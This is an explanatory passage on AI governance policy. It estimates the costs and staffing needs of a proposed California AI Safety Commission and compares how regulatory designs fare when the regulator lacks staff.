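The best cost estimate for an American approval system is for a proposed California ballot initiative, which would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission to certify companies' protection plans every year and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in their models' capabilities. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission and related enforcement would probably cost the state "tens of millions of dollars annually". Companies would have paid most of this cost through fees, penalties and an annual assessment of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue or, in some cases, a charge based on their research spending in the state.

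The industry could afford these sums. Even $90 million a year would be less than 12 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. At $300,000 a person, including overheads, $30 million would pay for about 100 staff, nearly three times the 36 in the EU unit that evaluates models. By comparison, the minimum that legislative staff expected the state Department of Justice to spend on enforcing SB 53 might pay for one or two people.

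Hiring specialists will be harder than raising the money, because the AI companies want the same people and can offer them equity. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

Under the December bills, that office would take on work quite unlike its usual disaster response. It would receive some incident reports within an hour, issue emergency orders, and review limits on computing power every three months. Outside evaluators could do much of the testing, but they couldn't make the state's decisions. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. If a legal duty depended on such a question, an official would have to understand both arguments and decide between them.

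The designs also fail differently when a regulator is short of staff. If the law lets a company go ahead whenever the regulator misses a deadline, most models will go ahead without a decision. If the company has to wait for an answer, the regulator will hold up safe models along with dangerous ones, and politicians will press it to hurry. A minimum standard would go unchecked for a while, but it would still be the law, and the Attorney General could enforce it as soon as an employee reported a breach.
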